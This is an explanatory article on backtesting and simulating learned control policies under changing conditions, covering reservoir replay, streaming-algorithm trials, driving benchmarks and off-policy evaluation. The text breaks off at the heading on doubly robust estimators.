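# Testing Learned Control Policies When Conditions Change: Historical Backtests and Simulated Scenarios

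## Policies, records, scenarios and changes of regime

A control policy is a rule that turns observations into actions. Examples include the rule for releasing water from a dam, the rule a trading program uses to place orders, and a car's braking controller. Engineers used to write most of these rules by hand, but now they often fit the numbers in a rule to data or have a learning algorithm find the whole rule. Before deploying a policy, testers can run it against the historical record or many simulated futures to look for failures without causing real damage. Both tests can mislead when the conditions of use differ from the conditions behind the training data, a difference known as distribution shift.

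### One reservoir

Take an invented reservoir that holds at most 100 units of water, above a town whose river channel carries 50 units a month before it floods. Storage at the end of a month is

Sₜ₊₁ = min(100, Sₜ + Qₜ₊₁ − uₜ)

where S is storage, Q the month's inflow and u the release. Anything above 100 spills over the dam and joins the release downstream. The policy sets the release from current storage and a forecast F of the inflow:

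uₜ = 0.2 Sₜ + 0.5 Fₜ

with the obvious limit that the dam cannot release water it does not have. The 0.2 and the 0.5 are the fitted part. With storage at 80 and a forecast of 20, the release is 16 + 10 = 26. If 30 units then arrive, the month ends at 84. If 60 arrive, the total comes to 114, 14 units spill, and 40 units pass the town without harm.

Real models differ from this mostly in detail. *How do the properties of training scenarios influence the robustness* (Cohen, Zeff and Herman, 2021) uses a daily simulation of northern California's Shasta, Oroville and Folsom reservoirs. Its storage balance is the same, except that it also subtracts evaporation. The release starts from the largest of three requirements (river ecology, flood control and water demand), and the model reduces it when storage and forecast together indicate too little water at the end of the year. The forecast is a regression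 of the remaining inflow on snowpack, with coefficients taken from past years. *Climate Adaptation as a Control Problem*, by Herman, Quinn and colleagues, gives the general form: next state = f(state, action, outside forcing), and action = π(information, θ), where an optimiser picks the parameters θ that minimise expected cost. The function π can range from a straight line to a neural network.

This month's release changes next month's storage, and next month's release depends on that storage. A policy operates in a closed loop when its actions change what it observes next. A tester cannot grade decisions in a closed loop one at a time, because a release that looks harmless in March may leave the town short of water in August. Under open-loop control, a planner sets the date of every action in advance, and later observations do not change the schedule.

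River inflow is an exogenous input because it does not depend on how much water the operator released last month. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) defines a class of decision problems in which such inputs are the only unknown, and the tester already knows how the system responds and what each outcome is worth. Its main case is a cloud operator who assigns virtual machines to servers. To a first approximation, the choice of server does not affect which requests come next. Whether an input is independent of the policy depends on the application. Market prices are the usual counterexample, because a large trader's own trades affect them.

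A backtest uses historical data to estimate how a policy would have performed in the past. The most direct form is replay, which feeds the recorded inputs to the policy and recomputes the system's response. For example, if the old operator released 40 units in the month with storage at 80 and inflow of 30, storage ended at 70. Replay keeps the inflow of 30 but replaces the final storage with 84, the level the new policy would have left, and continues from there. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, point out that one recorded input series can be used to evaluate any policy this way, but only if the system's response and the value of outcomes are known. Otherwise, the evaluation has to rely on logged decisions, which are records of the old operator's actions and what followed them. Estimating a new policy's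 value from decisions that another policy made is called off-policy evaluation.

The tester can also generate the inputs. A scenario is one simulated course of inputs and conditions, and a scenario ensemble is a large set of them, with or without probabilities. One model, the generator, produces the inflows, and another, the simulator (here just the storage equation), computes how the reservoir responds. A robustness measure then reduces the results to one number, such as the share of scenarios without a flood or the largest regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best result achievable in the same scenario.

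Historical backtests and simulated scenarios can rely on the same data. *Quadratic approximate dynamic programming for scheduling water resources* (2020) evaluates a learned policy on simulated inflows and then on the historical series. The study had fitted its inflow model to that same series, so the second test is not independent of the first.

### Four ways for a tested policy to fail

Suppose the policy passes its tests and fails in use. At least four different things may have happened.

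The policy may have taken the reservoir to states that the old operator never allowed. Suppose that operator cut releases sharply in every drought and never let storage fall below 50. Under the fitted rule, a long run of months with a correctly forecast inflow of 6 makes storage settle at 15, where the release is also 3 + 3 = 6. The river and the dam have not changed, but there is no record of what happens at 15, where the intake may start to draw in silt. This is a failure of coverage, the condition that the logged data contain the states the new policy would reach and the actions it would take.

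Work on learning from stored data often describes a learned policy reaching new states as a shift. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, reserve the word for a change in the mechanisms that generate the data, and count those new states as a gap in coverage. The dispute is partly about wording, but the distinction can matter in practice. If the storage equation still holds at 15, the tester can fill the gap by computation, with no new information about the river.

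Known conditions may also become more or less frequent. Suppose the fitted policy costs the town 1 million in an ordinary year and 11 million in a dry one, while a more cautious policy costs 2.5 million in either. The fitted policy averages 2.0 million a year if one year in ten is dry, and 3.5 million if one in four is. The cautious policy becomes cheaper once dry years make up more than 15% of the total, even though each year still resembles one in the record. Reweighting the recorded years would reveal this if each year's costs were independent of the year before. They are not fully independent in a reservoir, because a second dry year starts with whatever water the first one left.

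Inputs may also leave the recorded range. If the largest monthly inflow on record is 90, a reservoir that starts the month at 60 can always protect the town, because at most 50 units must pass downstream (60 + 90 − 100). An optimiser that has only this record gains no flood protection by starting lower. If 140 units then arrive, at least 100 must pass the town, whatever the release rule does that month. To keep the flow to 50, the reservoir would have had to start at 10. Planners routinely assume that inputs may leave the recorded range. In the 97 climate scenarios that Cohen and colleagues use, average annual streamflow at the end of the century ranges from about 50% below historical values to 50% above. *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (2026), a study of 14 sea gates on the Danish west coast, treats rising sea level as the expected shift and relearns its strategy as new forecasts arrive.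 Relearning helps with a slow rise, but less with a surge that exceeds anything in either the record or the forecast model.

Finally, the system may respond differently to the same input and action. If silt fills a fifth of the basin, capacity drops from 100 to 80. With the same storage of 80, release of 26 and inflow of 60 as before, 34 units spill instead of 14. The town then floods because 60 units pass it, even though the weather was not unusual. *Closed-Loop CO2 Storage Control With History-Based Reinforcement Learning and Latent Model-Based Adaptation* (2026) creates such a case for underground carbon storage by adding a leak to the simulator. The controller has the same actions and types of measurement, but its learned model of the site is now partly wrong.

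A regime is a period or condition in which inputs and system responses follow one stable pattern, and a change of regime can involve several changes at once. The Cantareira reservoirs, which supply metropolitan São Paulo, are a real example that is hard to classify. *Catastrophic Regime Shift in Water Reservoirs and São Paulo Water Supply Crisis* (2015) fits a model in which drought can tip the system out of its normal operating pattern into a low-water regime that then persists under a range of outside conditions. Operators began to cut releases only in March 2014, and too slowly to bring the system back. Unusual inputs started the crisis, but it is harder to say whether the system's response then changed or had always allowed a second stable state that had not appeared in earlier years.

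Other authors classify these changes differently. Wibowo and colleagues name five components that can change: the starting state, the observations, the way hardware or software carries out the policy, the system's dynamics and the reward. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark library, lists six sources of shift, including latency, the delay between choosing an action and executing it. Most of these count as a changed response if the system is described only by the readings the policy receives and the orders it gives. If a gauge drifts or a gate opens a day late, the same reading and order lead to a different next reading. The exception is a change in the value of outcomes, for example after new houses are built on the flood plain. This is the easiest change to handle because the tester can rescore old runs with the new values.

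Evidence that Wibowo and colleagues collect from existing benchmarks suggests that sorting changes in conditions by type is worthwhile. For a simulated running robot, random noise of a fixed size in the observations cut the policy's return by 84%, while noise of the same nominal size in the actions cut it by 34%. This gap means little, because equal noise need not be an equally severe disturbance. Stronger evidence comes from the CARLA driving simulator, where policies trained from camera images with a method called SVEA had a training score of about 90. They scored 98 under mild changes of weather and light, but 3.3 on unfamiliar road layouts with roundabouts, narrow roads and tunnels. Both tests put inputs outside the training range, yet success on one gave almost no indication of performance on the other.

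### What sixty years of record leave out

A record can lack a regime even when nothing changes. Call a flood a 1-in-100-year flood if each year has a 1% chance of one at least that large. If years are independent, the chance that a 60-year record contains none is

0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55

So a tester with 60 years of data is more likely than not to have no 100-year flood to replay. Sixty years is a realistic length; *Fill-and-Spill* (2024), for example, trains release policies for Folsom Reservoir and uses inflows from 1955 to 2020. The US Geological Survey (USGS), in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, uses the same arithmetic to get a 26% chance of at least one such flood during a 30-year mortgage. A record would need to cover about 300 years to have a 95% chance of including one.

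Having one 1-in-100-year flood in the record, as about a third of 60-year records do, helps only a little, because the policy is still fitted to a single date, storm shape and starting storage for a flood of that size. Herman and colleagues call this problem sampling uncertainty. They say a short record leads to overfitted policies when testers use it directly, and to a badly estimated generator when they use it to make scenarios. Drawing more scenarios from that generator does not correct the estimate.

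Historical records contain even fewer examples of regimes that last for years. A sixty-year record has only six non-overlapping decades. If each decade independently has a one-in-twenty chance of a severe drought, the chance that the record contains none is 0.95⁶, or about 0.74.

These figures all assume that years (or decades) are independent and that the yearly chance is constant. The USGS states the independence assumption in *Floods*. *Modelling the clustering of extreme events for short-term risk assessment* (2019) reports that a 1-in-50-year or rarer flood is regularly followed within months by another of similar size. Clustering makes a record without a flood more likely. Suppose the climate alternates between two equally common long phases, one with a 2% yearly chance of a flood and one with none, and the whole record falls within one phase. The average chance is still 1%, but the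 probability of a record without a flood rises from 0.55 to (0.98⁶⁰ + 1)/2, about 0.65.

The formula fails when the yearly chance of a flood, p, has a trend. In *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion*, Dell'Aira, Cancelliere and Meier (2025) let p vary from year to year. A product, (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, then replaces the power, and the expected wait for a flood depends on the starting year. If p climbs evenly from 1% to 3% over the 60 years, the chance of a record without a flood falls to about 0.30. The record is therefore more likely to include a flood than it would be at a steady 1%, but most of it comes from years when the chance of a flood was well below its current level. If p then stays at 3%, the probability of at least one such flood in the following 60 years is about 0.84.

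p is also uncertain, because analysts estimate it from the same short record. The USGS 90% range for the 1-in-100-year flood on the Big Piney River in Missouri is 36,600 to 56,400 cubic feet per second.

Markets probably fit both assumptions even less well. Turbulent days come in runs, and the chance of a crash depends on debt, regulation and how many other traders follow similar rules, all of which change, partly in reaction to the last crash. A 60-year series of exchange rates ending in 2026 begins under fixed rates, which governments abandoned in the early 1970s, so its first years are of almost no use for testing a policy that trades currencies today.

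The length of a record and the size of an ensemble are therefore poor guides to a policy's tested range, the set of conditions that its tests actually contained. Herman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of test. The first uses more scenarios from the same distribution and can show only whether a policy is overfitted to particular draws. The second uses scenarios with new distributions or new uncertain variables. Wibowo and colleagues would limit any claim of robustness to the changes that the tester tried. For replay, off-policy evaluation and simulated scenarios, the question is then which of the four changes (new states, new frequencies, inputs beyond the record, a different response) each can detect, and on what assumptions.

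## Replaying the historical record

A replay shows what would have happened under the new policy, provided that the recorded inputs would have been the same and that the simulator responds as the real system would have.

### Three months of replay

For the invented reservoir, the tester proceeds as follows:

1. Set storage to its recorded level at the start of the period.
2. Give the policy the current storage and the forecast as it stood at the time, and compute the release.
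3. Add the month's recorded inflow and compute the new storage and any spill.
4. Score the month, for example by whether the town flooded.
5. Return to step 2 with the computed storage, and continue to the end of the record.

Suppose the record contains the three months below. The operator released 40, 45 and 50 units, and the town stayed dry.

| Month | Forecast | Inflow | Operator's storage at start | Past the town | Policy's storage at start | Policy's release | Past the town |
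|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 26 | 26 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 70 | 45 | 84 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| 3 | 50 | 70 | 75 | 50 | 97.2 | 44.4 | 67.2 |

The fitted rule floods the town in month 3, when 22.8 units spill on top of the release. The flood happens because the rule kept extra water in the previous two months. A tester who checked each decision from the operator's recorded storage would have missed it. The operator had 75 units in storage, and with that amount the rule releases 40 units, 5 more spill, and the combined 45 pass the town safely. The extra water appears only in a calculation that carries the rule's own storage forward from month to month.

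In Herman and colleagues' general form, a replay computes

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, xₜ₊₁), with aₜ = π(sₜ, Fₜ)

where s is the state, a the action and x the recorded input. The exogeneity condition is that every xₜ (and every forecast) would have been the same if the new policy had been acting. The other condition is that f is right, including at states the old operator never visited.

Testers can check f in part by running the operator's own releases through it and comparing computed with recorded storage. Small errors in f can stay small when releases depend on storage. If the simulator leaves out 1 unit of evaporation a month, its storage is too high by some amount e. The rule releases a fifth of the simulated storage, so next month's error is 0.8e + 1, which levels off at 5 units. Under a fixed schedule of releases, the error would grow by 1 unit every month, reaching 60 after five years if the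 basin neither spilled nor emptied. Feedback does not always limit errors, and a rule that changes its release abruptly at some storage level can turn a small error into a large one.

The tester must also choose which f to use. Replaying 1960s inflows through the basin as it was then estimates how the policy would have performed at the time. Replaying them through today's silted basin is more informative about how the policy would perform in the future, but it no longer reconstructs a historical period.

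### Inputs that depend on the actions

Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022), in *CausalSim*, write the recorded input as a function of two things:

mₜ = g(aₜ, uₜ)

Here m is the logged data, a is the action taken at the time, and u represents unrecorded background conditions. Replay is valid if g does not depend on a, a condition called the exogenous trace assumption.

Inflow to the reservoir usually doesn't depend on the operator's decisions, because rain, snowmelt and upstream soil moisture determine it. But if the operator of a second dam upstream coordinates its releases with those of the first, part of the inflow depends on earlier decisions. A record of the town's water use has the same problem if the operator rationed water in dry years, because it then shows how much water people received rather than how much they wanted.

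A trader's own orders do enter the function for prices. Suppose a rule buys n shares and sells them an hour later, during which the recorded price rises by $0.30. Suppose also that each share traded moves the price by $0.00002 against the trader, and that this effect fades between the two trades. Replay gives a profit of 0.30n. The actual profit is

0.30n − 2 × 0.00002 n²

For 100 shares, replay gives a profit of $30, which is 40 cents too high. For 10,000 shares, it gives a profit of $3,000 when the trader would actually lose $1,000. An optimiser that tunes n on replayed prices would raise it without limit, because those prices don't respond to the size of the order. Real price impact is harder to model than in this example, partly because it can persist and change the prices the rule uses next.

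Nearby drivers are an even clearer example. The next position of the car behind depends on the position and speed of the car in front. In the log, a human drove the car in front. If a policy drives it in the replay, the recorded path of the car behind still reflects the human's driving.

### Sales records and demand

Inventory control comes close to meeting both conditions. A day's closing stock is its opening stock minus sales plus deliveries, so a tester can calculate it without fitting a model. Customers mostly do not know how much the shop ordered, so the order has little effect on demand. Stocking decisions therefore largely fit the class of problems that Sinclair and colleagues define, and a tester can use one series of daily demand to score any ordering rule.

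Replaying a shop's records can underestimate a new stocking rule because shops usually record sales, which are limited by stock, rather than demand. Suppose demand over five days is 12, 30, 18, 25 and 15 items, and the old rule fills the shelf to 20 every morning. Recorded sales are then 12, 20, 18, 20 and 15. With a margin of $5 per sale and a cost of $1 for each item left overnight, the old rule earns $410. A new rule that fills the shelf to 30 would earn $450, but a replay that treats recorded sales as demand puts its earnings at $360, because the records omit the 15 items that customers wanted but couldn't buy.

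So replay ranks the worse rule first. Replaying the old rule on the same file returns exactly $410, so this obvious check doesn't reveal the problem. Dropping the two sold-out days would not help, because demand was highest on those days. The shop needs a log of unmet requests or an estimate of what demand would have been. Even then, the data may still depend partly on the ordering rule if customers stop coming after finding the shelf empty or if suppliers take longer to fill large orders.

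### Video streaming

In video streaming the dependence is less obvious, and researchers have measured its effect. A streaming service cuts a video into chunks of a few seconds and stores each chunk at several levels of compression. An adaptive bitrate algorithm decides which version to send next. The player keeps a buffer of video that has arrived but not yet played, and playback stalls if the buffer runs out. Alomar and colleagues give the usual replay equation, in simplified form, as

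bₜ₊₁ = max(0, bₜ − sₜ/cₜ) + T

where b is the buffer in seconds, s the size of the chosen chunk, c the recorded download speed and T the chunk's playing time.

A log might show that the 4-megabit version of a 2-second video chunk arrived at 2 megabits a second, with 3 seconds of video in the buffer. If a new algorithm would have chosen the 8-megabit version, replay at the logged speed gives a 4-second download and a 1-second stall. But a connection takes time to reach the available bandwidth, so larger downloads often reach higher speeds. At 3.2 megabits a second, the 8-megabit version would arrive in 2.5 seconds, with no stall.

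*Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) reports a field trial on Puffer, a free website the team built to stream live television. Puffer randomly assigns each session to one of several algorithms without telling the viewer which. The main analysis covers 637,189 streams over about eight months of 2019, totaling 13.1 years of viewing.

| Algorithm | How it decides | Time stalled | Picture quality |
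|---|---|---|---|
| BBA | simple rule based on the buffer level | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| MPC-HM | plans ahead from an average of recent speeds | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | a more cautious version of the same | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |
| Pensieve | neural network trained by trial and error in simulation | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| Fugu | plans ahead from a forecast learned on Puffer's own traffic | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |

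Earlier papers had claimed gains of 10–15% for the planning approach and 12–25% for Pensieve, based on recorded speeds or short live experiments. On Puffer, neither the planner MPC-HM nor Pensieve clearly beat the simple buffer rule. Pensieve stalled slightly less often but had worse picture quality. Fugu beat the buffer rule on both measures. It learned only to forecast download times and left the decisions to a conventional planner.

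In the preprint of the same study, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) also ran the algorithms in an emulator, a test network that reproduces recorded speeds with real software at each end. Over more than 15 hours of US broadband traces, Pensieve stalled least, MPC-HM delivered the best picture, and nearly every algorithm looked like a sensible compromise between avoiding stalls and improving the picture. Results on the live site were markedly different, and a copy of Fugu trained in the emulator did worse there than any other algorithm. But copies trained on live data from February to May performed about as well in August as one retrained every day. The test could have missed a modest difference, but six months of change on the internet evidently mattered far less than the differences between the emulator and the internet.

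That gap has two plausible explanations. The traces may have come from unrepresentative connections, or replaying any trace may be wrong because speed depends on what the algorithm requests. Yan and colleagues retrained one algorithm on speeds recorded at Puffer and saw similar results, which suggests that the first explanation is at best partial.

Alomar and colleagues tested the second explanation directly on later Puffer data, which covered more than 230,000 sessions and 56 million chunk downloads between July 2020 and June 2021. Sessions were split at random among five algorithms, so each ran on the same mix of connections. If an algorithm's choices did not affect download speed, the distribution of speeds would be the same for every algorithm. It clearly differed between the two they compared, BBA and a version of BOLA. Any tester with randomly assigned data can run this check before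 trusting a replay.

They then held out one algorithm at a time, predicted its stall rate from the other four algorithms' sessions, and compared the prediction with the rate its users actually experienced. Plain replay was off by 49–68%. A neural network trained to predict the next buffer level from the recorded speed was off by 29–187%, so a faulty buffer formula is unlikely to be the main problem. With both methods, the predicted buffer levels were closer to those of the algorithm that produced the log than to those of the algorithm being tested.

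CausalSim, the paper's own method, was off by 2–28%. It estimates the hidden conditions u and replays those in place of the recorded speed. The simplest version assumes that speed is m = α(a) × u, where α(a) depends on the action and u on the connection. Suppose one group of sessions always requested small chunks and averaged 2 megabits a second, while another always requested large ones and averaged 3. Random assignment makes the average u equal in the two groups, so α must be 1.5 times as large for large chunks as for small ones. A session logged at 1.6 megabits a second with small chunks would then have run at 2.4 with large ones.

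The full method replaces the product with neural networks. One network estimates the background condition u from the action and the recorded speed, and another uses that estimate to predict which algorithm was running. Training penalises the first network when the prediction is correct, because the true background condition would not depend on the algorithm. Alomar and colleagues prove that the missing values can be recovered under certain conditions, including a sufficient number and variety of logged algorithms, but the proof does not extend to the neural version.

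The most convincing evidence for CausalSim is a prediction its team made before deployment. An earlier version of BOLA had stalled 82% more than BBA. Plain replay predicted that no choice of BOLA's two settings would bring its stalls below BBA's, while CausalSim predicted that the right settings would beat BBA. The team tried over 150 variants in simulation in two days and deployed one on Puffer. Plain replay had predicted that this variant would have 1.34 times BBA's stall rate, but the actual figure was about 0.7 times, so replay was wrong about which algorithm would stall more. This result comes from a single deployed variant, and its picture quality remained uncertain.

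The correction has limits. CausalSim ranked the two versions of BOLA, which perform almost alike, in the wrong order. The ordinary neural network was slightly better in about 30% of the pairings, mostly where the logged and tested algorithms made similar choices. Errors in the uncorrected simulators grew as those choices diverged, so replay is less reliable the more a learned policy's behavior differs from the existing policy's. The method also requires u to be independent of the actions. A change in how the network routes traffic would alter the path, and therefore the conditions that CausalSim holds fixed.

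Sometimes the log omits the quantity that a replay needs. Alomar and colleagues simulate a dispatcher that sends jobs to eight servers of different speeds. A job of size S takes S/r on a server of speed r, and the log contains only that quotient. Copying the recorded time to another server means assuming that all servers are equally fast. In this simulation, where the true processing times were known, CausalSim's median error in predicting them was 24%, compared with 124% for the ordinary neural network.

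Field trials are a difficult substitute for replay because stalls are rare and unevenly spread. Yan and colleagues calculate that even a year of viewing per algorithm would not be enough to reliably detect a 20% improvement in time stalled. Replay removes this noise by testing algorithms under identical conditions, but it leaves a bias that more data from the same log does not reduce.

### Other drivers

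A driving log doesn't show how the camera images and other road users would have responded to the policy's actions. The cameras filmed the view from the human's car, so the images stop matching as soon as the policy steers elsewhere, and the other road users were responding to the human. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tests that score a plan against the log, simulations in which other road users do not react, and simulations in which they do.

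The oldest method measures the average distance between the policy's planned path and the path the human drove. It needs no simulator, but it gives the same error to a plan that ends 2 metres left of the human's path, in an empty lane, and one that ends 2 metres right of it, in a parked lorry. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a small network matched the best systems on this measure using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road.

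*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that keeps the log but changes the scoring. The policy sees one real moment and commits to a 4-second plan. A simple vehicle model drives the plan while everyone else follows their recorded path. The score is

(no collision) × (stays on the road) × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

with each term between 0 and 1, so that hitting another vehicle normally brings the whole score to zero. The policy never sees the result of its own driving, which is why *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, still classes the benchmark as open-loop.

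*DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) restores one of the two kinds of feedback. The tested car drives continuously through digital copies of 15 Beijing intersections and sees new images as it moves, but other road users repeat recorded paths from 800 real scenes. The researchers chose replay partly for speed and partly because they consider current models of reacting traffic too immature and unstable at crowded intersections. Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, has both kinds of feedback but uses hand-designed traffic situations. nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded traffic, offers both replayed and reacting vehicles.

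Replayed traffic cannot react to the tested car, which can bias a test in either direction. Suppose another car followed the human driver 20 metres behind at the same speed, and the policy drives 2 metres a second slower than the human did. The replayed car hits the policy's car after 10 seconds, although a real driver would have braked. NAVSIM does not count rear-end collisions of this sort against the tested car, which removes the false alarm but also most of the penalty for careless braking. Wang and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which a policy cuts in sharply and looks safe because the other car holds its recorded course, when a real driver might brake or swerve into someone else.

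*NAVSIM* examined how much this matters for ranking policies by comparing its score with nuPlan's closed-loop score for 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners on 396 scenes. For every type of planner, its score tracked closed-loop results better than a distance-based score did. Agreement improved when the closed-loop runs were cut from 15 seconds to 4, which suggests that part of the disagreement comes from consequences that build up over longer runs. By default, though, the closed-loop runs also used replayed traffic. Switching to reacting vehicles changed the correlation little, but nuPlan's reacting vehicles follow a simple rule for keeping their distance and are hardly a full substitute for human drivers.

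Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the exercise with 83 planners, a modified score and reacting vehicles on both sides of the comparison. The score from a single 4-second plan correlated with the closed-loop score at r = 0.83, while distance-based measures showed almost no correlation. They then added a second stage, which uses artificial camera views generated before any test at points around the place the human reached after 4 seconds. The policy plans again from each of these views, and those close to where its first plan ended count most. This raised the correlation to 0.89. The second stage is a limited test of whether a policy can recover from its own small deviations, and most of the remaining disagreement presumably comes from behavior that two 4-second plans cannot capture.

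Wang and colleagues compared published NAVSIM scores with results on Bench2Drive. Eight of the 15 methods had scores on both, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.90. Three of the 28 pairs of methods changed order. The top two swapped places, and SafeDrive fell from third on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive, behind two methods it had beaten. With eight methods, the approximate 95% interval for the correlation is 0.5 to 0.98. Bench2Drive scores also vary by around 5 points between runs of the same model, and the reversed pairs differ by 6 to 9 points, so some of the reversals could be noise.

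The study attributes SafeDrive's drop in rank to excessive caution, since Bench2Drive penalizes slow driving. Its own data make this doubtful, because the version of Bench2Drive's scoring used for the comparison reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit, and SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than either of the two methods that overtook it. The paper also reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance from the human path and closed-loop results across seven methods, but the seven pairs it lists give about −0.14, and neither value is statistically distinguishable from zero.

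A high correlation across very different planners is useful for discarding weak ones. It is less useful for choosing between two good candidates with similar scores, which is usually the choice a developer faces. All three comparisons also measure a replay against a simulator. None of these driving studies includes a live trial like Puffer's, which compared algorithms on real connections with real viewers.

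### What one sequence leaves open

If both conditions hold, as they nearly do for the reservoir, the replay shows how the policy would have performed on the one sequence of inputs that occurred. It can also fill gaps in coverage, but only to the extent that f holds at storage levels where nobody has measured the response.

A total score over the whole record can hide how little of it was difficult. In the driving data behind NAVSIM, a dummy policy that holds its speed and direction scores 79%, against 91% for the human driver. NAVSIM removes the trivial scenes and those with unreliable labels, after which the dummy scores 22% and the human 95%. Similarly, most months in a reservoir record pose no problem for any reasonable rule. The few difficult months largely determine which rule looks best, and trying many rules on those same months inflates the winner's score.

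Even a corrected replay is less reliable when conditions change. When Alomar and colleagues deployed their tuned algorithm, Puffer's viewers and connections were no longer those in the log, and BBA delivered a different picture quality than before, so they chose not to compare predicted with actual stall rates. The relative result held up better. CausalSim had predicted that BBA would stall 58% more than the new variant, and on the live site it stalled 43% more. Comparisons between policies may often remain useful after a moderate shift that makes the absolute figures useless, although one case cannot establish how often. If the system itself now responds differently, replay will show the effect only if the tester first changes f to match.

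Replaying the historical record cannot test how a policy responds to inputs that never occurred. A second rule could match the fitted reservoir rule for forecasts up to 90 units, the largest in the record, and open every gate for higher ones. The two rules would make the same release in every historical month, so their replay scores would be identical. With 10 units in storage and 95 correctly forecast, however, the fitted rule sends 49.5 units past the town and the second sends 105. A neural network could easily behave like the second rule, because nothing in its training constrained its response to forecasts above 90.

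## Estimating a policy's value from logged decisions

Replay needs a simulator that the tester trusts, which hospitals don't have for their patients and lenders don't have for people in debt. But both have logs of past decisions and how the patient or debtor responded. Off-policy evaluation can use these logs to estimate a new policy's value without a simulator, but only if the old policy sometimes took the actions that the new one would take.

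### Weighting logged sequences

Let μ be the old policy, π the new one, and P(s′|s,a) the unknown probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The old policy produces a particular sequence with probability

p(s₁) × μ(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁,a₁) × μ(a₂|s₂) × P(s₃|s₂,a₂) × …

The new policy's probability has π in place of each μ. When the tester divides the second probability by the first, the p and P terms cancel and leave the weight

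w = [π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂)/μ(a₂|s₂)] × …

A sequence that is three times as likely under the new policy counts three times. If sequence i had total outcome Gᵢ, the estimate from n sequences is

V̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢGᵢ

This is importance sampling, which testers also use to draw rare simulated scenarios more often. The estimate is unbiased if the tester knows μ's probabilities, μ gives some chance to every action π might take, and the recorded states contain everything that influenced both μ's choices and the outcome. The tester doesn't need to know P, but P must be the same when π is used as it was when the log was recorded.

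Suppose the new policy always takes a particular action at each of 10 steps, and the old policy takes that same action with probability 0.5 each time. A logged sequence then matches the new policy at every step with probability 0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024. Of 10,000 logged sequences, about 10 match, each with a weight of 1,024, and the rest have a weight of zero. If the new policy succeeds half the time, the standard error of its estimated success rate is about 0.23. Running the new policy directly for five sequences would be about as precise. Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of logged sequences, reduces the standard error to about 0.16 but generally adds a small bias.

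Rare failures are even harder to estimate. If the new policy fails in 2% of sequences, there is an 82% chance that ten matching sequences contain no failure. If sequences have 20 steps instead of 10, there is a 99% chance that the log contains no match. The estimated value and its apparent standard error are then both zero.

Researchers call this growth of variance with the number of steps the curse of horizon (Wang, Gao and Zha, *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). It also affects policies that differ less sharply. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates a family-support programme in which the old policy visits a family with probability 0.2 to 0.6, depending on how well the family is doing, and the new policy does so with probability 0.9 or 0.1. A common measure of effective sample size is the number of logged sequences divided by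 their average squared weight. With the survey's transition probabilities, 500 logged sequences have an effective size of about 130 at 4 steps and about 2 at 16.

One remedy is to weight states instead of whole sequences. If d_π(s) and d_μ(s) are the shares of time that the two policies spend in state s, the new policy's average reward is the logged average of

[d_π(s)/d_μ(s)] × [π(a|s)/μ(a|s)] × r

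The action ratios no longer multiply over time. But the tester has to estimate the first ratio from the log, and the recorded state must contain everything that affects what happens next.

Neither version works on a log from a fixed rule. If the reservoir's old operator always released 40 units when storage was 80 and the forecast was 20, no weighting of the log can be used to estimate what would have happened with a release of 26.

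### Fitting a model of value

A tester can instead fit a model of outcomes to the log and apply it to the new policy's actions, an approach called the direct method. For sequences, the usual version is fitted Q evaluation. Q(s,a) is the expected total outcome of taking action a in state s and following π from then on. It satisfies

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[Q(s′, π(s′))]

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The algorithm starts with Q = 0, computes the right-hand side for every logged transition, fits a regression to the results, and repeats. It can learn from every logged step, including steps in sequences that depart from the new policy elsewhere, so its estimates usually vary much less than those from importance sampling.

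They can also be badly biased. The regression must be flexible enough to represent the right-hand side for any Q it might produce, an assumption called completeness. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Bennett, Kallus and colleagues, 2024) notes that without completeness, the iterations can diverge or settle on a wrong answer. The update also needs a value for the new policy's action at s′. If the log doesn't contain that action, the regression extrapolates, and the next iteration passes any error back to earlier states.

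Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, used stored data from simulated robots to study what happens when a learning algorithm optimises against value estimates made from logged data. On a hopping robot, with data from a partly trained policy, an algorithm that kept alternating evaluation and improvement scored 54. One that made a single improvement, and so never had to evaluate a new policy, scored 83. On a running robot, with data from random actions, the repeated method scored 16 and the single-improvement method scored 7. They attribute the failures of the repeated method partly to the difference between the old and new policies, and partly to the optimiser favouring actions whose value the model overestimates. They expect repeated evaluation to work when the data set is large and covers the states and actions well.

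### Doubly robust estimators

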